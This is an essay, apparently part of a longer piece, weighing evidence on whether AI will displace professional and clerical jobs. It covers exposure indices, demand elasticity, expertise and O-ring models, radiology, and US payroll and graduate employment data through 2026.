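In March 2026, Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a measure they call observed exposure, which combines the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if the 2023 ratings class it as exposed and enough people use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if users hand the whole task over to Claude and half weight if they only use Claude as an aid. If they hand it over in 40% of uses, the weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

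According to the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Observed exposure in the same occupations was 33%. The 61-point gap is good evidence that employers haven't yet used AI for everything it can do, but it's a poor measure of how much remains, because some of it comes from the method. If programmers used Claude for all their tasks but always as an aid, their score would be 50% at most. Work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't count. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the measure also excludes any task the 2023 raters considered impossible, even if thousands of people now use Claude for it every day.

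About 30% of workers have no measured exposure, among them cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders. Most other occupations also score low. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.077 and a median of zero across 756 occupations, with only 67 occupations above 0.30. Compared with workers who have no exposure, the most exposed quarter earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree (17.4% against 4.5%). This fits premise 2, since people with degrees do more of the work that people already give to AI.

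Massenkoff and McCrory also compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no exposure. They found no clear change in the gap since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so a rise in unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6% would have been obvious.

People aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation than in 2022, while older workers saw no such fall. The result was barely statistically significant, though it agrees with payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had studied. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to university.

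### Liability and the task that matters most

The 2023 raters marked authorising drug refills as directly exposed. This seems right, since a language model could easily speed up the paperwork. Yet Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it. One likely reason is that somebody has to take responsibility for a wrong prescription, and exposure scores don't account for who that would be.

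Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them alone and how much harm a mistake would cause. If a mistake could injure or kill someone, the activity scores zero, however capable the AI. If it could lead to a serious lawsuit, the score can't exceed 0.3. Only low-risk activities that AI does well get the full score of 1.

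Gao and Huang then apply a weakest-link rule, under which a task scores only as high as its lowest-scoring activity. If AI can safely do four of a task's five activities but the fifth could kill someone, the average would be 0.8, but the task scores zero under this rule because a person still has to be there.

On this index, only 41 of 923 occupations score 0.60 or more, and 474 score below 0.30. Data scientists come first at 0.71, followed by editors and mathematicians. Oral surgeons and dishwashers both score zero. These scores help correct the idea that machines will soon take over every desk task they can do, but much of the result follows from the index's rules. Gao and Huang chose the cap of 0.3 themselves, call it provisional, and did not measure how employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit. When they tested looser and stricter rules, the scores changed but the ranking hardly did.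 A more basic weakness is that all four models date from 2024, so the index may underestimate what AI can do now. But human managers and lawyers gave doubtful cases higher risk ratings than the models did, so real employers may be more cautious than the index implies.

Gao and Huang apply the weakest-link rule within each task, but they score the whole occupation as an average weighted by importance. Like the other scores, theirs doesn't show whether the job still needs a person for the tasks AI can't do. Suppose AI can do seven out of ten tasks in each of two occupations. In one, the remaining three are filing, ordering supplies and answering the door, while in the other they include the operation that patients come for. Both occupations score 0.7, but only the first employer could consider managing with far fewer people. Similarly, AI can mark pupils' homework, but the school still needs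 someone to manage the class.

An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't tell us whether AI will replace workers or help them, even if AI can do the occupation's main task. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between the two. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the measures and found that they increasingly agree that high-wage jobs are the most exposed, but that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

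### What two centuries of patents suggest

Older technologies offer some evidence about how exposure affects employment. Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of the tasks in census occupations, and counted a task as exposed when a patent described something very similar. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) reports that manual tasks were by far the most exposed in the nineteenth century. Cognitive tasks began catching up around the middle of the twentieth century, when computers arrived, but manual tasks remained more exposed overall.

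From 1910 onwards, employment generally grew more slowly in jobs that were more exposed to technology. But when technology affected only a few of a job's tasks, employment grew faster, apparently because workers could concentrate on the rest. The same average exposure can therefore raise or lower employment in a job, depending on how it is spread across the tasks.

Liu and colleagues then simulated the effects of AI over the next five to ten years. They expect demand for white-collar work to fall relative to blue-collar work, reversing the pattern of most of the twentieth century. Blue-collar jobs could therefore make up a larger share of the total without growing in number. They assume that AI will affect employment in much the same way as earlier inventions did.

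The forecast supports the idea that AI will displace desk work before physical work, but not that it will displace the most highly trained workers first. Liu and colleagues expect the largest fall in jobs that require an average amount of education, and they expect clerical work to decline. Clerks also rank high on the other measures. By the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 90% of office and administrative tasks, almost as much as the 94% in computing and mathematics. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and data-entry workers. Typists, data-entry workers, receptionists and mathematicians are all among the top 15 on Gao and Huang's index.

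## When automating tasks removes jobs

Whether employers need fewer professionals once AI does their tasks (premise 3) depends on how customers respond to lower prices and on which parts of the job AI takes over.

### How customers respond to lower prices

Let s be the share of a profession's labour that AI takes over, and let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by one percent. For simplicity, assume that AI costs almost nothing to run, wages stay the same, and prices fall in line with labour costs.

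Each contract or tax return then needs only 1 − s as much labour as before, so its price falls to 1 − s of the old price. Customers respond by buying (1 − s)⁻ᵉ times as much. Multiplying this quantity by the labour in each unit gives employment as a share of its old level:

(1 − s)⁻ᵉ × (1 − s) = (1 − s)¹⁻ᵉ

If AI does 60% of the work and e is 0.5, employment falls to 0.63 of its old level (the square root of 0.4). The table shows the change in employment for other values.

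| Share of the work AI does | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −16% | 0 | +20% |
| 60% | −37% | 0 | +58% |
| 90% | −68% | 0 | +216% |
| 99% | −90% | 0 | +900% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

The formula no longer applies in the last row, where AI does all the work (with an elasticity above one, it would mean dividing by zero). Employment there is zero however much customers buy. In the right-hand column, the profession has grown tenfold by the time AI does 99% of the work, and it disappears when AI takes over the last 1%. So growth in a half-automated profession doesn't show that its jobs are safe.

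Bank tellers experienced a milder version of this. According to *How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13. But branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers kept rising for two decades. It peaked in 2008 and then fell, probably because of online banking. Employment in British textile manufacturing also rose sharply as machines took over much of the work, then declined several generations later.

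The table overstates employment in many services because labour is only part of their price. Suppose it is half, and the rest goes on rent, equipment and materials. Automating 60% of the labour then lowers the price by only 30%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment falls by 32% instead of rising by 58%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.6 for employment not to fall. If firms keep some of the savings as profit, prices fall even less.

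Demand can also become less elastic as prices fall. Someone who could never afford a lawyer may have a will drawn up once it costs a tenth as much, but won't need many more wills if the price keeps falling.

So far, s is probably small in most professions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI raised productivity by 15–30% in field experiments up to 2025, which corresponds to an s of about 0.13 to 0.23. With an elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5, the formula gives a change in employment between a 12% fall and a 14% rise. The effect on a whole job would usually be smaller because the experiments covered only selected tasks, although AI has improved since. Changes of this size are easy to miss among normal fluctuations in hiring.

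### Whether AI takes over the expert tasks

It matters whether AI takes over the hardest part of a job or the easiest, a difference the formula ignores by treating every hour of work alike. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that anyone who holds a job has to be able to do all of its tasks that machines don't. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Each worker becomes more productive and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

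Autor and Thompson's main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as recording transactions and kept those that required problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as working out prices and kept counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

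Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations to check whether this pattern was general. They estimated how much expertise each task required by counting words that are rare in everyday English and used mostly in one field, such as masonry or engineering. Relative to the average, pay generally rose and employment fell in occupations that came to require more expertise, while the opposite happened in those that came to require less. Employment also tended to fall in occupations that lost more tasks than they gained, an effect separate from the change in expertise.

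Autor and Thompson assume in their model that the elasticity of demand is above one, so higher productivity alone doesn't reduce employment. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. That would explain the lost jobs, but it would less easily explain the higher pay.

Qualified accountants have done better than the clerks. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of being automatable. The United States still has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, a 2026 essay by an economist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow by 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6%. Software took over ledgers and spreadsheets,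 but accountants still interpret tax law for particular clients and sign the audits that banks rely on.

This record comes mostly from software that could do only the inexpert part of accountancy. A language model might also interpret tax law. If it did so reliably, the expertise model would predict the reverse, and people with much less training would enter the profession and accept lower pay. The number of accountants might even grow, which would not count as displacement as defined here, but people who had spent years qualifying would be worse off. Something similar could happen to doctors if, as Silicon Continent suggests, nurse practitioners with AI support take on cases that used to require a doctor. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same technology can make some elite occupations harder to enter and others easier.

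Rising pay doesn't show that an occupation is safe either. Silicon Continent reports that employment of US travel agents is more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved to richer clients and more complicated trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

### When the remaining tasks matter more

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one badly done step can ruin the value of all the others. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to the tasks within a job in *O-Ring Automation*. They argue that when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest, and doing those better raises the value of the whole.

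Suppose a radiologist has eight hours a day for two tasks, reading scans and advising other doctors about them. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the two qualities multiplied together, since good advice about a misread scan is useless. Four hours on each gives 4 × 4 = 16. If AI reads the scans at quality 4, the radiologist can spend all eight hours giving advice, and the value doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. Even an AI that reads scans less well than the radiologist did, at quality 3, raises the value to 3 × 8 = 24.

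An exposure score would count half of this job as exposed, although the radiologist has become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

But suppose AI can also give advice, at the same quality as it reads scans. At quality 4, AI alone would produce 16 and AI with the radiologist 32, so the radiologist adds 16. At quality 6, AI alone would produce 36 and the two together 48, so the radiologist adds only 12. At quality 8, the radiologist adds nothing. If AI couldn't give advice, the radiologist's contribution would keep growing as AI got better at reading scans. Gans also warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is a realistic possibility.

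Job losses could also come suddenly. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines that automating one task costs an employer $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the employer spends the money and still has to pay the worker, whereas automating the last remaining task saves the whole salary. Firms may therefore put off automation for years and then adopt a lot of it at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. One reader took this to mean that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable until their value suddenly drops.

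*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason to expect a slow start. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones, so workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could do, to stay in practice. Automating the first few of these linked tasks then has little effect on output, and automating the rest has a larger effect.

Imas's conclusion conflicts with the claim that AI will displace the highly trained professions first. The number of essential tasks in a job may matter more than whether the person works at a desk. Management consultants have higher exposure scores than truck drivers, but they do research, analyse data, present results and look after clients, while a long-haul driver mostly drives. Imas thinks the about three million Americans who drive trucks have more reason to worry than the consultants. By the same reasoning,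 a junior lawyer who only reviews documents is in more danger than the partner who argues with the other side.

The O-ring argument depends on extra time being useful. In the example, doubling the hours of advice doubled its value, which is unlikely in practice. If the other doctors needed only four hours of advice, the hospital could give each radiologist twice as many patients. It would then need half as many radiologists, unless cheaper and faster scans brought in more patients.

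### What happened to radiologists

Radiology is a popular test because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was growing fast. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, add that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, but this is poor evidence about who will interpret the scans, because technicians operate the scanners.

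US regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, according to Imas. Imas sees them as a case of the O-ring effect, with AI doing routine pattern recognition and doctors concentrating on complex cases and patients. This is possible, but the tools may not save much time yet. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that tools for finding abnormalities can even slow radiologists down, because radiologists have to work out which findings are real. If AI has taken over only a small share of the work, employment would hold up under any of these theories.

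A shortage of radiologists also makes their jobs safer for now. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that hospitals are buying AI to get through more scans rather than to replace radiologists. A hospital with three unfilled posts can automate three people's work without dismissing anyone. We will learn more about premise 3 once hospitals have filled those gaps. Radiology's record so far refutes Hinton's timing, but not the idea that AI could eventually displace radiologists.

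### When AI makes professionals interchangeable

AI could also lower professionals' pay without taking over any of their tasks. In *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026), people still do every task, but employers standardise some tasks so that the result no longer depends on the worker's skill. For example, warehouse workers used to remember where each product was, but now follow directions from a handheld device.

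Output can be modelled as zᵏ × q¹⁻ᵏ, where z is the quality of the employer's technology, q is the worker's skill, and k is the share of tasks the employer has standardised. When k is 0.5, replacing a worker with someone half as skilled reduces output by 29%. When k is 0.9, it reduces output by only 7%, so the employer can hire almost anyone, fill vacancies quickly and offer lower pay.

Fukui and colleagues fitted this model to US data from 1980 and chose the cost of standardising so that the largest firms grew as much in the model as they did in reality. In the model, pay at firms with at least 10,000 employees fell by about 8%, while output per worker rose by more than 25% and employment grew. The result requires large firms to standardise more than others. If all firms were identical, workers could find another job as easily as employers could replace them, and labour's share of output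 wouldn't fall.

Their evidence comes mostly from shops, restaurants and other low-wage services, so applying it to professions is speculative. If AI marked the same suspicious spots for every radiologist, hospitals might care less about whom they hired. We would then expect lower pay and about as many jobs, but salaries don't show this so far. Breast radiologists' pay may change sooner for a different reason. *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026) reports physician Wendie Berg's suggestion that their pay may shift dramatically if AI reads scans by itself, because employers now base it mainly on how much work each radiologist does. If AI took the easy scans, radiologists would have fewer to be paid for.

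### What else delays displacement, and whether better AI would remove it

Even when AI can do a task, several things can keep a person in the job. Of these, better AI would most directly reduce the need to check AI's work. If checking a contract takes 40% of the time that writing it used to take, AI can save at most 60% of the labour. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over*, the economist Lukas Mann says he now spends "a lot less time writing code, and a lot more time checking code". As AI makes fewer mistakes, people can check smaller samples, and other AI systems can do some of the checking.

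Until then, the people who check AI's output need to know the work well. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that you can't safely delegate a task unless you understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. This gives hospitals a reason to keep training radiologists to read scans themselves, but the reason weakens if AI becomes so reliable that human checkers mostly introduce errors.

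Better AI would also reduce the cost of passing work between machines and people. Silicon Continent describes a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years and still needed human agents. A routine question can turn into a delicate complaint, and the firm found it too expensive to keep switching between AI and people. An AI that could also handle the complaint would make the switch unnecessary.

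Licensing laws are a different kind of barrier, because better AI doesn't remove them. Only legislators can allow a machine to sign an audit or represent someone in court, and 80,000 Hours expects doctors and lawyers to lobby against such changes. Better AI would still put pressure on these laws, since they would cost patients and clients more while protecting them less.

A licensing law can also require a professional to sign off on work without protecting the number of professionals employed. For example, one accountant might approve the audits that ten used to prepare. If AI does 99% of the work and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, nine in ten accountants lose their jobs despite the signing requirement. To protect more of them, the law would have to limit how many audits each person may sign.

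The need for someone to be liable also remains as AI improves. If an audit is wrong, banks and regulators want someone they can sue, dismiss or blame, and an AI can't fill that role today. Silicon Continent accepts that an AI could in principle acquire the necessary legal standing, but notes that the courts, company registers and licensing systems that make people accountable took centuries to build. AI may need far less time, because the company that sells it could accept liability. Waymo's cars already carry passengers with no driver to blame for a crash. An insurer could similarly cover an AI accountant once it knew how often the AI made mistakes, and better AI would make that insurance cheaper.

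*What will remain for people to do*, an essay on a world in which AI does every useful task better than people, predicts that some work will survive because customers prefer a human, and some because people believe a human should make moral judgements. Better AI wouldn't remove either reason, though a lower price might outweigh the first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of wedding music. Most couples would rather have live musicians, but most use a recording because it is much cheaper. People may insist on a human judge to sentence them but be willing to let AI draft their lease.

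New tasks can also make up for lost ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, who found that new kinds of work pay more because they create demand for expertise that few people have yet. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, this pay premium averages about 1.8% among otherwise similar workers. It is nearly 5% for job titles that appeared between 2000 and 2018, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s.

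The new tasks won't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. If AI reads scans, someone has to monitor how well it reads them. Gans points out that a hospital could give this work to its radiologists or hire a separate specialist, and hiring the specialist would create a new job without saving a radiologist's job.

New tasks also help workers only until AI can do them. In the past, many new kinds of work took decades to automate, which gave people time to train and build careers. If Amodei is right that AI companies can close most gaps in AI's abilities within months, a new task may be automated before people can finish training for it.

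## What employment records show so far

If employers already need fewer professionals because AI does their tasks, as premise 3 predicts, employment records should show some sign of it. The records can also help show who loses work first. Senior professionals, junior professionals and clerks all do desk work that AI can partly do. If clerks and juniors lose their jobs while seniors keep theirs, that would suggest long experience protects people from automation, at least for a time.

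By mid-2026, employment in the United States had hardly fallen among experienced professionals, but it had fallen among clerks and among young people in occupations exposed to AI. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, with their ages and, for most, their job titles. They sorted occupations into five groups using GPT-4's exposure ratings from 2023 and measured how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

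Employment in the sample grew by about 6% across all ages, and by about 4% even in the group most exposed to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the rest, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. About half of the 19% gap is growth that never happened, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

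Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. A general slump in the exposed industries is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would normally hurt older workers too.

Firms mostly hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI rather than dismissing those they had. Young people already in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022. Reduced hiring counts as displacement if AI is the reason, as with the law firm that stops taking graduates and shrinks as people retire. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and other jobs, but ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed professions.

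Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand whole tasks to Claude or use it as an aid. Young workers' employment did worse in occupations where people delegated more, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). Young workers did no worse in occupations where people used Claude more as an aid, and workers over 40 did slightly better. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since it's hard to see why higher interest rates would particularly hurt occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude. But the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, so some employers may have cut junior hiring first and delegated more to AI afterwards.

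One possible reason young workers suffer most is that they know mainly what textbooks and courses teach, which AI has also learned, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. This explanation applies Polanyi's paradox to age. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that depend on formal, documented knowledge, but that relationship was no longer statistically significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

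### What changed since November 2025

The version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in November 2025 reported a 16% relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later 19%. The 16% came from a statistical model that compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that one firm's bad year wouldn't distort the result. The 19% is a simple comparison across all firms, and the earlier figure calculated that way is the 15% from July 2025.

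The comparison within firms has become less convincing. For the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles from workers' own records. When they applied the selection rules of the first version, from August 2025, to the new data, the estimated decline in the most exposed group shrank from about 11% to about 5%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the second most exposed group, it stayed at 10–12%.

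Brynjolfsson and colleagues also qualified two earlier claims. In November 2025 they wrote that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models came into wide use, and that worse schooling during the pandemic did not drive their results. They now report that young workers' employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that accounting for education shrinks the gap by half or more. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, they write that they do not regard any single study as definitive.

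ADP's clients aren't a perfect sample of the economy, because they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. At these firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percentage points behind that in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2 points, and the true difference could easily be zero.

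In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The two sources differ most on education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs did slightly worse than others at ADP's clients but grew much faster than others in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of this difference. The decline therefore looks real in the industries that employ most consultants, bankers and programmers, but it may be much smaller across the whole economy. Some young people who would once have joined a bank may now work for a hospital or a city government.

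### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If firms are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, more recent graduates might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer (June to August) than in the rest of the year, because a new class has just graduated. They therefore compared the summer of 2026 with previous summers.

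Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, and there was no sign of that by August.

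This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because young people can lose access to one kind of job and take another. Of every 100 people aged 22 to 25 in ADP's sample in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 worked in the others. By June 2026, the first number had fallen to about 51 and the second had risen to about 47, so a count of all employed young people would show a decline of only 2% in three and a half years.

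The two studies also cover different people and periods. Many of the young workers in exposed jobs, such as customer service agents, have no degree, so Fairlie and Wu wouldn't count them among recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four years, and the gap in ADP's records was already growing for most of that time. A slow decline that began in 2023 would make those years worse too, so 2026 wouldn't stand out. The survey also reaches fairly few recent graduates each month, so there could have been a rise too small to be statistically significant.

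A third study, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), ranked college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually took. According to the Census Bureau's summary, employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates in the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who works in a shop, for example, earns less than earlier graduates did but doesn't count as unemployed.

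Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that computer science graduates have found it as hard to start a career as people who graduate into a major recession. The technology industry had also hired unusually many people in 2021 and then cut back, which would have hurt these graduates even without AI. Hill (2026) concludes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the new research on majors strengthens the case that AI played a role but doesn't rule out the cutback as an explanation.

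### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimate of lost work counts jobs that were never created. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would imply. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued.

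White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for a little under half of the gap between actual and projected white-collar employment. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued, and it might not have continued even without AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

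In Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, describes a "white-collar core" of industries that produce more than 40% of US output with 20% of the country's workers. Over three years, these industries increased their output while employing fewer people. AI could explain this, but so could earlier overhiring. A firm that hired ten more people than it needed in 2021 could let them go in 2023 without producing any less. Axios notes that the job cuts began long before AI advances threatened to cause wider losses.

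The researchers also examined job advertisements. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs in industries that use AI widely was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. This matches the payroll study's finding about which workers are losing out, although the decline is much smaller.

An estimate for whole industries doesn't show whether the missing jobs are professional or support roles. Levanon's white-collar core employs 20% of US workers, which is roughly the 32 million jobs in the newer estimate. If both use the same definition, the count of missing jobs covers receptionists and analysts at a bank but not engineers at a car factory.

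### Clerks and professionals

Levanon has also compared occupations and found a sharp difference between clerks and professionals. Employment is falling among bookkeepers, receptionists and most other office support workers, and almost as fast among wholesale sales representatives. Unlike typists, whose numbers have been falling for forty years, these occupations were still growing a few years ago. They are also shrinking within individual industries, so the decline isn't simply due to weakness in the industries that employ many clerks.

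Employment in most professions kept growing. Annual growth rose from 1.6% to 2.9% for engineers, from 2.0% to 4.1% for life scientists and from 4.7% to 5.5% for operations managers. The number of lawyers also continued to grow. Levanon's explanation is that the shrinking jobs are the most codifiable, meaning roughly those an employer could describe completely in written instructions.

This is less surprising than Fast Company Middle East suggests. Exposure rankings often put managers and lawyers above clerks, but clerks also score high, and the scores don't predict whose jobs employers will cut.

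The growth of the professions is consistent with the decline among young workers in ADP's records, because fewer than one in ten workers in that sample are aged 22 to 25. If a profession loses 11% of its youngest workers while its older workforce grows by 10%, total employment still rises by about 8%. Engineering employment can therefore grow while new graduates struggle to find a first job.

Experience may also protect clerks less. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment did worse in jobs exposed to AI than in others for workers up to age 30, not just 25.

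The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) attributes most of this difference to workers without a bachelor's degree. Women hold most clerical jobs in the United States, so the difference may be another sign that clerks are losing work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found steeper declines for young women than for young men.

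### Separating AI from other causes

Any of four developments in 2022 could have reduced junior hiring. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March, firms were ending their pandemic hiring spree, many people kept working from home, and ChatGPT came out in November.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some alternative explanations by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are otherwise similar. If interest rates explained the gap, it should disappear among occupations equally sensitive to interest rates. The table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

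| Difference between occupations taken into account | Estimated gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity ratings are based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected manufacturing and construction, so they may miss what happened in 2022 to software firms that had relied on cheap borrowing.

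The end of pandemic hiring explains more of the decline, but probably not all of it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed technology firms or computer occupations from the data, the gap hardly changed. They also found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

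This argument treats 2018–2019 as normal, which it may not have been. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that recent graduates' employment advantage over other workers has been shrinking since the 2010s. If that trend had resumed after the pandemic, exposed jobs would have fallen below their 2019 position even without AI.

The timing of the fall in hiring also gives some reason to doubt that AI caused it. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records of hiring by industry and found a fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, and some evidence of changes beginning around the start of the pandemic. Even a fall immediately after the release is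 suspiciously early, since few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

Tucker's records also show that the hiring rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but mainly because those industries employed fewer young people. The recovery therefore doesn't mean that the lost jobs came back. If an industry shrinks from 100 young workers to 80 and its yearly hires fall from 20 to 16, its hiring rate is still 20%.

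Deming suspects remote work instead. A New York Fed analysis, reported by OPB, found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. It also found that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

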